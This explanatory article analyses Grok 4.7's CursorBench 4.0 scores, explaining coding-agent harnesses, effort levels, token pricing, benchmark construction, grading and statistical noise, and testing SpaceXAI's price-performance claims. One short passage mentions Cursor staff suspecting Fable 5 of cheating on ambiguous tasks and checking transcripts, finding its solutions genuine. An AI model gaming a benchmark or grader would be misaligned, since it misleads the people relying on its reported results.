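# Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.0 and other long coding tasks

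## Background: Grok 4.7, Cursor and how coding agents are tested

Grok 4.7 is a large language model that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released on 21 September 2026 for programming and office work. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), the company's announcement, reports a score of 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0 at "extra high" effort, the model's most thorough setting. CursorBench 4.0 tests AI models on programming jobs taken from real work. Grok 4.7's predecessor, Grok 4.6, scored 40.4% at high effort, and Fable 5.1, from the rival company Anthropic, scored 51.8% at its maximum setting.

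The test comes from Cursor, which has made an AI programming assistant since 2023. Cursor also helped to train Grok 4.7, and SpaceX now owns both. Its purchase of Cursor took effect on 14 August 2026, according to Verdict, a little over five weeks before Grok 4.7's release.

Musk founded SpaceXAI as xAI and later folded it into SpaceX. The model card for Grok 4.6 describes SpaceXAI as a trading name of XAI LLC. Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, was the first Grok model under the new name and the first that the company trained with Cursor, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, and Grok 4.7 less than six weeks later.

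### What SpaceXAI changed in training

SpaceXAI built Grok 4.7 on a new, larger base model. A base model is the result of the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it. Companies often reuse one base model across several releases (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*), so the change is bigger than the step from 4.6 to 4.7 suggests.

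The announcement doesn't give the model's size, but Musk said on X that it has 2.1 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. 凤凰网's *马斯克预告Grok 4.7* (2026), a Chinese news report of 2 September, reproduces his earlier post and puts Grok 4.6 at 1.5 trillion, which makes the new model 40% larger. Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*, had already reported the 2.1 trillion figure in July. Musk's post is not a perfect guide to the finished product, because he also said the model would be slightly slower to serve than Grok 4.6, and SpaceXAI later announced the same speed for both.

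Reinforcement learning comes after the base model is trained. The model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt (for programming, often by running tests on the finished code), and training adjusts the parameters to make whatever led to good scores more likely. For Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI made this phase longer and the tasks harder, and gave more weight to problems that need many hours of work. The company says the resulting model is better at verifying its own work and managing long stretches of text. Cursor had given a similar account of Grok 4.5, which Canadian Lawyer's *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* quotes. Cursor said that practice in realistic environments teaches a model to use tools, recover from mistakes and verify results, and that many of the practice problems had to be too hard for even the best existing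 models.

Suppose that a model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and that a single uncorrected mistake ruins the job. It then completes a 10-step job about 90% of the time, but a 100-step job only 37% of the time. If it catches and repairs half of its mistakes, its success rate rises to 95% on the 10-step job and 61% on the 100-step job. Real programming is less brittle than this, since many mistakes do no lasting harm. Still, checking should help most on long-horizon tasks, which need many dependent steps and often hours of an agent's work.

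It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because SpaceXAI's announcement has no comparison that isolates one change from the others. SpaceXAI also did not publish the length of the reinforcement learning run or the share of many-hour problems in it. The rise from 40.4% to 46.3% could come mostly from either the bigger base model or the extra reinforcement learning. Some of it may come from the higher effort level at which SpaceXAI reported Grok 4.7's score.

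### One coding task, step by step

CursorBench tests coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase (the files that make up a program) in a loop, reading files, editing them and running commands.

In a hypothetical case, a company sells software that emails weekly reports to its customers, and the reports have arrived an hour late since the clocks went forward in March. A programmer types "reports are an hour late since Sunday, please fix" into a coding agent and goes to lunch.

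A language model only takes in text and produces text, so it needs a harness to do anything else, such as open a file. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and a working environment. Its first message to the model contains general instructions, a list of the available tools and the programmer's request. Cursor's harness includes tools for searching the codebase, reading and editing files, running commands in a terminal and operating a web browser, according to Cursor's documentation page *Grok 4.6*.

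The model requests a search of the code for the word "schedule". The harness runs the search and adds the result, a list of fourteen files, to the conversation. That is one step of the loop. In step 2 the model requests the most likely file, and the harness adds it to the conversation. The file stores each sending time as a fixed distance from Greenwich time, which is correct only in winter. In steps 3 and 4 the model reads two more files that use the stored time. In step 5 it rewrites the calculation. In step 6 it runs the project's tests, and one fails because the monthly invoices depended on the old calculation. The model reads the invoice code in step 7, corrects it in step 8, and in step 9 reruns the tests, which all pass. In step 10 it writes a short summary for the programmer and requests no more tools, which ends the loop.

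An agent that stopped after step 5 would have fixed the reports and broken the invoices, and the programmer might not have found out until the end of the month.

A benchmark repeats this process over a fixed set of tasks. For each task, the testers give the agent a fresh copy of a codebase and a request, let the loop run until the agent stops or runs out of time, and grade the result. They are also testing the harness, because a model with a poor search tool will miss files it could have found with a good one. Developers can run Grok 4.7 in several harnesses, such as Cursor, SpaceXAI's own coding tool Grok Build, or software from other companies. SpaceXAI also trained the model to work in a harness named Grok Bot. According to Deutscher, Grok Bot can split a job among several agents that check one another's output.

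Developers can also choose an effort level, which sets how much the model reasons and works before it finishes. Grok 4.6 offers low, medium, high (the default) and extra high, and Cursor's results for Grok 4.7 cover the same four levels. Fable 5.1 also has max, which is above extra high. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* describes these settings as a trade-off between more reasoning and a shorter wait. In the late-reports example, an agent at low effort might skip the extra reading in steps 3 and 4, while one at extra high might add a test for the day in autumn when the clocks go back. On CursorBench 4.0, Cursor counted an average of 40 steps per task for Grok 4.7 at low effort and 88 at extra high.

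Each row of Cursor's results table covers one configuration, meaning one model at one effort level. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, also lists most models separately at each effort level, with the cost, tokens and steps for each. The rows are easy to mix up. Deutscher's news report on the release gave Grok 4.7's average cost as $4.69 per task, which is the figure for high effort, but the configuration that scored 46.3% cost $6.01.

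### Tokens and the bill

Companies charge for language models by the token, a unit of text about as long as a word or part of a word. SpaceXAI's prices for Grok 4.7 start at $2 per million input tokens (text the model reads) and $6 per million output tokens (text it writes), the same as for Grok 4.6. A fast variant of Grok 4.7 writes at twice the speed for twice the price. The announcement lists GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at $4 for input and $20 for output, and Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50.

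The words "start at" matter for long jobs because xAI's price page for the older model, *grok-4.6*, lists different rates for requests above 200,000 tokens. On the same page, cached input, which is text the model has already processed in an earlier request, costs $0.50 per million tokens instead of $2.

Coding agents depend heavily on that discount. A model keeps no memory of its own between steps, so the harness has to send the whole conversation again each time. Suppose that the first message about the late reports holds 10,000 tokens and that every step adds 3,000, of which the model wrote 500 and the tools returned the rest. Over *n* steps the model reads

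10,000*n* + 3,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. For the ten steps above that comes to 235,000 tokens of reading, against 5,000 of writing. At the full rate the reading would cost 47 cents and the writing 3 cents. If the old price for cached input also holds for Grok 4.7, as SpaceXAI's promise of an unchanged price implies, then 198,000 of the input tokens get the discount and the whole job costs about 20 cents.

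The *n*² term makes long jobs expensive. On the same assumptions, a job of 25 steps costs about 77 cents and a job of 50 steps costs about $2.47, more than three times as much. At step 83 the conversation reaches 256,000 tokens, which Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives as the model's limit in its standard mode. A long mode takes 500,000. Beyond the standard limit, the harness must shorten the conversation or switch modes, which is one reason a model for long jobs needs to handle long context well.

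Real usage is also skewed towards input tokens, though less heavily. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that input tokens account for close to 70% of what coding agents cost at Cursor, even though each output token costs several times as much.

A model that takes twice as many steps as a rival can cost more to run, even if its tokens are half the price. Cursor therefore also publishes the average cost per benchmark task, calculated at published token prices and including tasks the agent failed to solve.

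### The price-performance frontier

SpaceXAI's announcement places Grok 4.7 "at the frontier in price-performance", which is a claim about score and cost together. It does not present the model as the highest scorer on CursorBench 4.0, although Musk had predicted on X in August that Grok 4.7 would surpass every other model. Three invented configurations show what being at the price-performance frontier means.

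| Configuration | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | $12 |
| B | 46% | $5 |
| C | 43% | $7 |

B dominates C because it scores higher and costs less, so on these numbers nobody has a reason to pick C. The choice between A and B depends on the buyer. A scores six points higher than B but costs more than twice as much, which may be worthwhile for a bank but not for a student. A configuration is on the price-performance frontier if no other configuration matches or beats it on both score and cost while being better on at least one of them. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not.

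Being on the frontier is a weak distinction. Ties aside, the highest-scoring configuration is always on it, whatever it costs, and so is the cheapest, however badly it scores. A configuration's place on the frontier also depends on which others are in the table. Removing B would put C on the frontier without any improvement in C, because A, the only other configuration left, costs more.

The chart behind SpaceXAI's claim plots five models: Grok 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The claim is about Grok 4.7's place among those five in September 2026. If Cursor later tests a cheaper or better model, Grok 4.7 may no longer be on the frontier.

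## What CursorBench 4.0 measures and how it is scored

CursorBench 4.0 measures how often a coding agent finishes a programming job from a brief, often vague description. Cursor collects the tasks, runs the agents in its own harness, grades the results and publishes the scores. The tasks are private, so nobody outside the company can rerun the test, and most public knowledge of it comes from Cursor.

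### Why Cursor distrusts public benchmarks

The best-known public coding benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks made from bug reports in open-source projects. Cursor's research team raises four objections to such tests in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the company trained one of its own models.

One objection to public benchmarks is that they test the wrong sort of work. SWE-bench consists mostly of isolated bug fixes, and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, includes puzzles such as computing chess moves. Another is that the requests are too detailed. Real requests usually allow several good solutions, so a benchmark that accepts only one must either mark the others wrong or specify the solution in the request, in which case the model doesn't have to work out what the user meant. Public tasks also leak into training data, and OpenAI stopped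 reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that leading models could reproduce the official fixes from memory. Finally, public benchmarks mostly check whether the code works, while programmers also care about readability, speed, cost and how the agent behaves while it works.

The evidence for leakage is good, but its effect on scores is easy to overstate. The essay *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified but only 45.9% on the newer SWE-bench Pro, and attributes the drop to contamination. SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also harder, so some of the drop would have happened without contamination.

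Cursor also complained that Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap Anthropic model, scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, almost level with GPT-5's 74.9%. *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's promotional interview with Nate Schmidt, who maintains Cursor's model evaluations, gives a similar reason for building CursorBench: public scores no longer matched how developers received new models.

In March 2026 Cursor published a chart comparing benchmark rankings with its measurements of real use. CursorBench followed those measurements more closely than public benchmarks did, according to Heloir Yan's *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain* (2026). Heule and Katz describe two such measurements at Cursor in *Continually improving our agent harness*. One is the "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code that is still in the user's codebase after a fixed time. For the other, a language model reads users' replies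 to the agent and judges whether they were satisfied. Users are probably satisfied if they move on to the next feature, but probably not if they paste in an error message.

CursorBench has been checked against real use more than most benchmarks have. But all of that evidence comes from people using Cursor, and the chart is six months older than version 4.0. The evidence supports using CursorBench to choose a model inside Cursor, but it is weaker support for ranking models in general.

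### From a real request to a benchmark task

The tasks come from Cursor engineers' ordinary work. An engineer asks the agent for something, the agent writes code, and the engineer eventually commits (saves) a version of it to the project's shared history. A tool named Cursor Blame traces the committed code back to the request that produced it. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* explains that Cursor collects these pairs and cleans them up. The request becomes the task, and the committed code becomes the reference answer.

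This procedure probably underrepresents jobs that engineers abandoned, because a request that never led to committed code has no reference answer.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* attributes the tasks to Cursor's own engineering team, although Cursor's results page describes them as coming from "real Cursor sessions", which could suggest customers' sessions. The team builds an AI programming tool and has had a lot of practice giving instructions to one, so a high score may be less informative for someone maintaining a bank's payroll system.

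In the same report, the median CursorBench request was 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. The median reference answer changed 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. These figures are for CursorBench-3, the March 2026 version, and Cursor has not published equivalent figures for 4.0. Heloir Yan argues that the public benchmarks, with their long requests and short answers, test whether a model can follow a specification, whereas CursorBench tests whether it can work out what somebody wants from a short request.

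The shortest request Cursor has described is a stack trace (the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes) with the word "fix". The agent has to infer that the user wants the crash to stop, find the cause (which may be far from the line that crashed), change the code and check the result. In another task, the user blames the wrong module, and the agent has to notice this instead of repairing code that works.

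Cursor's research team has described two tasks in more detail. In one, an engineer complains that a program reports "failed after 3 attempts" even though the second and third attempts succeeded. The agent gets the request, a pointer to about 35 lines of code and a folder of logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings. The source code contains no obvious mistake, so an agent that reads only the code could easily miss the bug. The bug comes from esbuild, a tool that translates newer JavaScript into an older form. The translated code doesn't clear the error from one attempt before the next begins, so the program raises the old error again after a success.

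In the other task, some chat responses repeat themselves in growing fragments ("Now I", then "Now I need to updat"), and the engineer wants to know how common the problem is. The agent must write a program that detects the fault in 954 response files, tune it to exclude normal responses, and produce an exact count. A simple detector would miss a second form of the bug, which starts with a growing fragment and then repeats one line.

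### Running and grading the agents

For CursorBench-3, Cursor's research team ran the agent just as it would run for a user. The team ran the whole task set several times and averaged the accuracy, because the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

The score therefore measures the model and the harness together. Heule and Katz write that Cursor spends weeks adapting the harness to a new model before its launch. For example, OpenAI's models were trained to edit files by writing a patch, and Anthropic's by replacing one piece of text with another, so Cursor gives each model the editing tool it was trained to use. Estimates of how much a harness matters vary widely. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* cites one comparison in which three products running Opus 4.5 differed by 17 tasks out of 731, or about two percentage points,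 and another in which the same model scored 42% with one harness and 78% with a different one.

Cursor's harness also changes over time. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), a page that tracks the results, gives an example from version 4.0. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.2, a model released in November, Cursor attributed part of the model's score to improvements in the prompt and harness. If Cursor tested two models months apart, their scores in the 4.0 table may therefore come from different versions of the harness.

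An agentic grader, which is a language model that examines the agent's work, marks the answers. It can accept a solution that differs from the committed code. This flexibility is necessary when the request is one word long, because fixed tests written around one engineer's solution could reject a better one. However, the grader can make mistakes, such as accepting a convincing explanation of a fix that doesn't work.

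Sources differ on what counts towards the score. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* lists correctness, code quality, efficiency and behaviour. Epoch AI describes the published figure as a correctness score. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also reports the main result as accuracy, and it describes separate tests, each with written marking criteria, for code quality, ambiguous requests, instruction-following, interruptions and "eager editing" (changing code when the user only asked a question). The 46.3% is therefore best read as a measure of correctness, though correctness can include understanding the request.

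When a score looks too good, people at Cursor also read the transcripts. Schmidt told Anthropic that the team suspected cheating because Fable 5 did so well on the ambiguous tasks. The team read its reasoning on the hardest of these tasks and concluded that the solutions were genuine.

Cursor doesn't disclose several things that a reader would need to judge a score:

- the number of tasks, and how many there are of each type
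- which model does the grading, what instructions it has, and how often it agrees with human graders
- the time limit for each task
- how many times each agent attempted the 4.0 tasks

Keeping the tasks secret makes sense because publishing them would let them leak into training data, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of tasks or the time limit.

The time limit could matter a lot on long jobs. If an agent needs 70 minutes and the limit is 60, it will probably get no credit for a nearly finished solution. This is more likely at higher effort levels, which take more steps, or with a slow connection to the company serving the model.

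### From version 3.0 to version 4.1

Cursor's changelog lists what changed in each version but gives no dates. The dates below come from other pages, and most show only that a version was in use by that date.

| Version | Changes to the tasks | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | First set in the changelog: edit, refactor and bugfix problems | March 2026 |
| 3.1 | Added codebase understanding, bug finding, planning and code review; improved the grading criteria for some edit tasks | By 18 May 2026 |
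| 3.2 | Added instruction following and advanced tool use | Before version 4.0 |
| 4.0 | Added long-horizon problems of six types | By 10 September 2026 |
| 4.1 | Modified the instruction-following problems; raised the agents' time limit | Between 16 November and 1 December 2026 |

Cursor announced its method in a blog post on 11 March, and Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, discussed a version 3.1 score on 18 May. LLMReference first recorded results for version 4.0 on 10 September, the day it checked Cursor's page, so 4.0 may have appeared slightly earlier. Version 4.0 was therefore public at least eleven days before Grok 4.7 came out.

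Version 4.0 seems to have added new tasks while keeping some of the older ones. Cursor introduced the instruction-following problems in version 3.2 and was still modifying them for version 4.1, so they were presumably in 4.0 too. Cursor doesn't say how many of the other older tasks it kept.

The new tasks made the benchmark much harder. Fable 5 scored 72.9% at max effort on an earlier version, while its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 51.8% at the same setting on 4.0. Because the difficulty changed, the lower score doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is the worse programmer, and scores from version 3.2 can't be compared directly with Grok 4.7's 46.3% on 4.0.

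### The six problem types added in 4.0

Cursor names the six types but doesn't define them, so the definitions below are based on how programmers ordinarily use the terms and on what Cursor has written about similar tasks. The examples are invented and again use the company whose weekly reports arrived an hour late.

- An edit changes what a program does. The company might want customers to choose the hour at which their report arrives, which would mean changing the settings page, the database and the scheduler.
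- A refactor reorganises code without changing what it does. The reports and the invoices might each have their own copy of the time calculation, and the agent would merge the two copies while keeping every sending time the same.
- An investigation ends in a finding, and may not require a change to the program at all. The agent might have to establish which customers received late reports, and since when. The task about the 954 chat responses is of this kind.
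- Intent understanding means working out what the user wants from a request that is incomplete or mistaken. A programmer might write "scheduler broken again" when the scheduler is fine and the mail server has stopped responding.
- Managing jobs means starting commands that run for a long time, watching them and dealing with failures. The agent might resend 40,000 reports in batches, notice that one batch has stalled and restart only that one.
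- Design adherence means building something that matches a given design. This could be a picture of how a page should look, or the rules by which a team organises its code. Cursor's phrase fits both.

Version 3.0 already included edit and refactor problems, so only their length is new in 4.0. Managing jobs reflects a change in how people use agents. Cursor's research team reported in March that developers were increasingly handing agents long-running commands, experiment monitoring and data analysis. Intent understanding resembles one of the separate tests in the same report and seems to have moved into the main benchmark.

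The table has only one overall score for each configuration. Two models that score 46% could have different strengths. If one is good at refactoring and the other at monitoring jobs, a buyer who needs only one of these skills can't tell from the table which model to choose.

### How Cursor calculates the cost of a task

Cursor counts four kinds of token and multiplies each by the price that the model's maker publishes:

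cost of a task = input tokens × input price + cache-read tokens × cache-read price + cache-write tokens × cache-write price + output tokens × output price

Cache reads are the discounted cached input described earlier. Cache writes are the tokens that the provider stores so that they can be read later, and some providers charge extra for storing them. Cursor divides the total cost of all the tasks by the number of tasks.

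The table also has a token column, and it is natural to assume that these are the tokens in the bill. They can't be. Grok 4.7 at extra high effort has 70,141 tokens per task in this column and a cost of $6.01. At $6 per million, the standard price of output and the dearest of Grok 4.7's starting rates, those tokens come to

70,141 × $6 / 1,000,000 = $0.42

or 7% of the bill. Even at the doubled price of the fast variant they would cost only 84 cents. The column must leave out most of what Cursor counted in the $6.01.

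The token count probably includes only output tokens. Cursor's research team used completion tokens, another name for output tokens, to measure efficiency in March, and the figures for the other models in the table are consistent with this. Fable 5.1 at max effort has 117,236 tokens, which at its output price would account for $5.86 of its $17.28 bill. For GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort, the tokens would account for $0.86 of $8.23.

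On that reading, the remaining $5.59 of Grok 4.7's bill paid for text that the model read. It would buy 2.8 million tokens at the full input price of $2 per million, or 11.2 million at the cached price of $0.50. Over 88 steps, that averages 32,000 to 127,000 tokens per step, which is reasonable for a conversation that the harness resends every time. Input would make up 93% of the cost, well above the nearly 70% that The Pragmatic Engineer reported for coding agents at Cursor generally. Input's share should be higher in longer jobs, since the conversation keeps growing.

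The 4.0 table gives only the average cost per task, so readers can't tell whether Grok 4.7's typical task cost $6 or a few very long ones raised the average. For example, if nine tasks cost $2 each and a tenth costs $42, the average is $6. In the March report, Cursor's research team gave the median cost, which would be $2 in this example.

The costs depend on list prices, so they can change without a new test. On 5 October LLMReference recorded a cost of $9.67 per task for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at max effort. After Cursor updated the prices, its table showed $7.05, with the same score, tokens and steps. A price cut of that size can move a model onto the price-performance frontier or push a competitor off it.

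### How much of a score is noise

Cursor warns under its table that results vary and that small differences "may not be statistically meaningful". It doesn't say what counts as small. Without the number of tasks, outsiders can't calculate the threshold exactly, but a rough estimate is still useful.

Suppose that the benchmark consists of *n* tasks, drawn at random from all the tasks that Cursor might have used, and that an agent either passes or fails each one. If its score is *p*, the standard error, which is the typical distance between this score and the one it would get on an endless supply of such tasks, is

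√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score of 46.3%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.2486. The task counts below are illustrative assumptions, and each range covers about two standard errors on either side of the score.

| Assumed number of tasks | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 36.5% to 56.1% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 39.4% to 53.2% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 41.9% to 50.7% |

Cursor would need four times as many tasks to halve the error. Running the same tasks again helps less, because it evens out the luck of individual attempts, but the tasks may still happen to suit one model. If Cursor averaged several passes for 4.0, the true errors are somewhat smaller than those in the table.

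Comparisons between two models are more reliable than the ranges suggest, because both models are tested on the same tasks and often fail the same ones. For example, if two models attempt 200 tasks and their results differ on only 40, with the first model succeeding on 26 of those and the second on 14, the first leads by 6 points. The standard error of that gap would be about 5 points if the two scores were treated as unrelated, but it is 3.1 points when calculated from only the tasks on which the models differ. The lead would then be fairly good, though not conclusive, evidence that the first model is better. Only Cursor can do this calculation for the real table, since it requires the result of every task.

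Gaps of a point or less mean very little. With 200 tasks, half a point is one task, and that is the gap between Opus 5 at max effort (46.6%) and at extra high (46.1%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash even scored higher at medium effort (46.3%) than at high (45.6%). More reasoning may have made the model slightly worse, but chance is the simpler explanation.

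## Grok 4.7's scores on CursorBench 4.0

Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0 at extra high effort. Cursor also tested the three lower effort levels, which SpaceXAI left out of its launch table.

| Effort level | Score | Cost per task | Tokens | Steps | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.1% | $1.58 | 15,677 | 40 | $4.77 |
| Medium | 41.6% | $3.49 | 36,683 | 60 | $8.39 |
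| High | 43.9% | $4.69 | 56,382 | 71 | $10.68 |
| Extra high | 46.3% | $6.01 | 70,141 | 88 | $12.98 |

The last column, which is not from Cursor, is the cost per task divided by the score. If the score is the share of tasks that the agent finished, this gives the average cost per finished task, including the money spent on failed attempts.

Raising effort from low to medium gives the biggest improvement, adding 8.5 points for an extra $1.91 per task, or about $22 for each additional task solved. Going from medium to extra high adds 4.7 points for another $2.52 per task, or about $54 for each additional task solved. Paying $54 is probably worth it if a finished task saves a programmer a couple of hours, but not if it saves ten minutes.

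Raising effort from low to extra high adds 13.2 points to Grok 4.7's score but only 6.5 to Fable 5.1's. Even at low effort, Fable 5.1 scores 45.1% in an average of 51 steps, while Grok 4.7 at medium effort scores 41.6% in 60 steps.

Cost also rises faster than the number of steps. Grok 4.7 takes 2.2 times as many steps at extra high as at low but costs 3.8 times as much, because the average step costs about 7 cents instead of 4. One would expect this when the harness resends a growing conversation at every step.

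### The September field

Cursor doesn't date the rows of its table, so working out which models Grok 4.7 faced at its release takes a second source. LLMReference recorded 43 configurations of ten models on 10 September. Grok 4.7's four settings bring the total to 47. These are the fourteen with the highest scores:

| Configuration | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, max | 51.8% | $17.28 |
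| Fable 5.1, extra high | 51.6% | $13.01 |
| Fable 5.1, high | 49.2% | $9.08 |
| Fable 5.1, medium | 46.8% | $7.05 |
| Opus 5, max | 46.6% | $11.95 |
| **Grok 4.7, extra high** | **46.3%** | **$6.01** |
| Opus 5, extra high | 46.1% | $11.43 |
| Fable 5.1, low | 45.1% | $5.44 |
| Opus 5, high | 44.7% | $9.00 |
| Grok 4.7, high | 43.9% | $4.69 |
| Opus 5, medium | 43.3% | $6.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 41.7% | $8.23 |
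| Grok 4.7, medium | 41.6% | $3.49 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, max | 41.6% | $2.64 |

Five configurations scored higher than Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.0. Four were settings of Fable 5.1, the best of which led by 5.5 points. The fifth was Opus 5 at max effort, whose 0.3-point lead is too small to show that it is the better model. Musk's August prediction that Grok 4.7 would surpass every other model was wrong on this benchmark.

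### Was Grok 4.7 on the price-performance frontier?

SpaceXAI claimed that Grok 4.7 is on the price-performance frontier. At extra high effort, Grok 4.7 would be off the frontier if another configuration had scored at least 46.3% for $6.01 or less. Of the 43 configurations that LLMReference recorded, 32 cost $6.01 or less. The table below lists the highest-scoring of these for each of the ten models.

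| Model | Best setting at $6.01 or less | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Low | 45.1% | $5.44 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Max | 41.6% | $2.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Max | 41.3% | $5.14 |
| Opus 5 | Low | 40.7% | $4.87 |
| Grok 4.6 | High | 40.4% | $5.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 39.6% | $4.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 37.7% | $4.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Max | 35.9% | $1.03 |
| Sonnet 5 | Extra high | 32.0% | $4.55 |
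| Composer 2.5 | Only one listed | 27.7% | $0.68 |

None of them reached 46.3%, so the claim was true of this field. The five configurations with higher scores all cost at least $7.05.

It is unclear whether Cursor added any models to its table in the eleven days between LLMReference's record and Grok 4.7's release. By early November the table contained several models that beat Grok 4.7 on both score and cost, and LLMReference never listed some of them. If Cursor added one of these unlisted models before 21 September, the claim was already false at launch.

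It didn't hold for long. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, one day after Grok 4.7 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Cursor had listed Opus 5.5 by 5 October, and at high effort it scored 56.0% for $3.97.

### How large the advantage was

At low effort, Fable 5.1 scored 1.2 points lower than Grok 4.7 and cost 57 cents less per task. At medium effort, it scored half a point higher and cost $1.04 more per task. Score differences this small are within the likely noise, so a rerun could easily put Fable 5.1 at low effort ahead of Grok 4.7, and Grok 4.7 would then no longer be on the frontier.

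Grok 4.7's advantage over Opus 5 is much clearer. Opus 5 at max effort scored about the same as Grok 4.7 at extra high but cost twice as much. For each of Opus 5's four other settings, a Grok 4.7 setting scored higher and cost less. Grok 4.7 at high effort also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at max by 2.2 points, for $4.69 per task instead of $8.23. Cost differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

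SpaceXAI advertises Grok 4.7 as "half the price of comparable models". By cost per task, that is true compared with Opus 5 but not with Fable 5.1 at a comparable score. Fable 5.1 costs five times as much per input token and more than eight times as much per output token, but its average task at low effort cost less than Grok 4.7's at extra high effort.

Part of the explanation is that Fable 5.1 took fewer steps than Grok 4.7 (51 against 88) and used half as many tokens. If the token column counts only output, as seems likely, output cost $1.74 per task for Fable 5.1 and $0.42 for Grok 4.7, while everything else cost $3.70 and $5.59. Grok 4.7 therefore spent more on input than Fable 5.1 did, despite its much lower input price. The extra steps alone probably don't account for this. If the conversation grows at the same rate, an agent that takes 1.7 times as many steps reads about three times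 as much text, which should still cost less at a fifth of the price. Grok 4.7 may have added more text to its conversation at each step or received a smaller discount on cached input, but Cursor's table doesn't separate the two.

The fast variant of Grok 4.7 is worse value. If the $6.01 reflects the standard price, the same work would cost about $12 on the fast variant, while Fable 5.1 at high effort scored 49.2% for $9.08. Someone waiting for the answer might still prefer the fast variant for its speed, which Cursor's table doesn't include.

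### Which settings were on the frontier, and for whom

By the same test, 14 of all 47 configurations are on the frontier, including Grok 4.7 at high and extra high effort. Grok 4.7 fails the test at medium and low effort. Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, matched Grok 4.7's medium score of 41.6% for 85 cents less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored higher at max effort than Grok 4.7 did at low effort (35.9% against 33.1%) and cost less ($1.03 against $1.58).

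SpaceXAI's chart omits Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Among the five models it includes, all four Grok 4.7 settings would be on the frontier. The omission doesn't affect the 46.3% result, but it wrongly makes Grok 4.7 look like the best choice for cheap work too.

A place on the frontier doesn't tell a buyer when to choose a configuration. Suppose that a finished task is worth *v* dollars to the buyer and a failed one is worth nothing. The best configuration is then the one with the highest value of

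*v* × score − cost per task

At *v* = $90, Grok 4.7 at extra high effort comes out at $35.66 per task, compared with $35.20 for Fable 5.1 at high effort and $35.15 for Fable 5.1 at low effort. Grok 4.7 is the best choice in the September field when *v* is between about $72 and $106. Muse Spark 1.3 at max effort is better between about $28 and $72, GPT-5.6 Luna is better below about $28, and Fable 5.1 is better above about $106. Grok 4.7 at high effort is on the frontier but isn't the best choice at any value of *v*.

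I wouldn't put much weight on the exact range, since it would disappear if Grok 4.7's score were one point lower. The more useful result is that the top choices at $90 are so close that a buyer could reasonably choose between them based on speed, or on how well each model handles their own code.

### The rivals in SpaceXAI's launch table

Beside the chart, SpaceXAI published a table that compares Grok 4.7 with Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 on seven benchmarks. Cursor's page for Grok 4.7 repeats SpaceXAI's comparison with these three models. Opus 5 is in the chart but not in the table.

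The table leaves out Opus 5, one of the two models that scored higher than Grok 4.7 on CursorBench, so Grok 4.7 appears second when it was third among the models in the chart. Opus 5 cost twice as much per task for nearly the same score, which is one of Grok 4.7's best results, but the table would not show this even if it included Opus 5, because it lists token prices rather than cost per task. Token prices make Grok 4.7 look cheaper than it was in use. GPT-5.6 Sol's input price is double Grok 4.7's and its output price is more than triple, but its average task at max effort cost only 37% more.

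In other respects the table is fair to the other companies' models. SpaceXAI listed both at max effort, the setting at which they score best on CursorBench, and it included Fable 5.1, which has the top score in four of the seven rows. Grok 4.7 leads in two rows, electrical engineering and legal work.

The choice of OpenAI model is harder to defend, because SpaceXAI's table uses the older GPT-5.6 Sol throughout, even though OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 18 days before Grok 4.7. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got Astra first, and access for paying ChatGPT customers and developers was due to follow within days.

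SpaceXAI leaves Astra, OpenAI's newest model, out of the coding comparison but includes it further down the same page, in a chart of results on GDPval, a test of professional office work. Astra came last in that chart with an Elo score of 1,542 (higher is better), behind Fable 5.1 at 1,735, Grok 4.7 at 1,695 and Grok 4.6 at 1,605.

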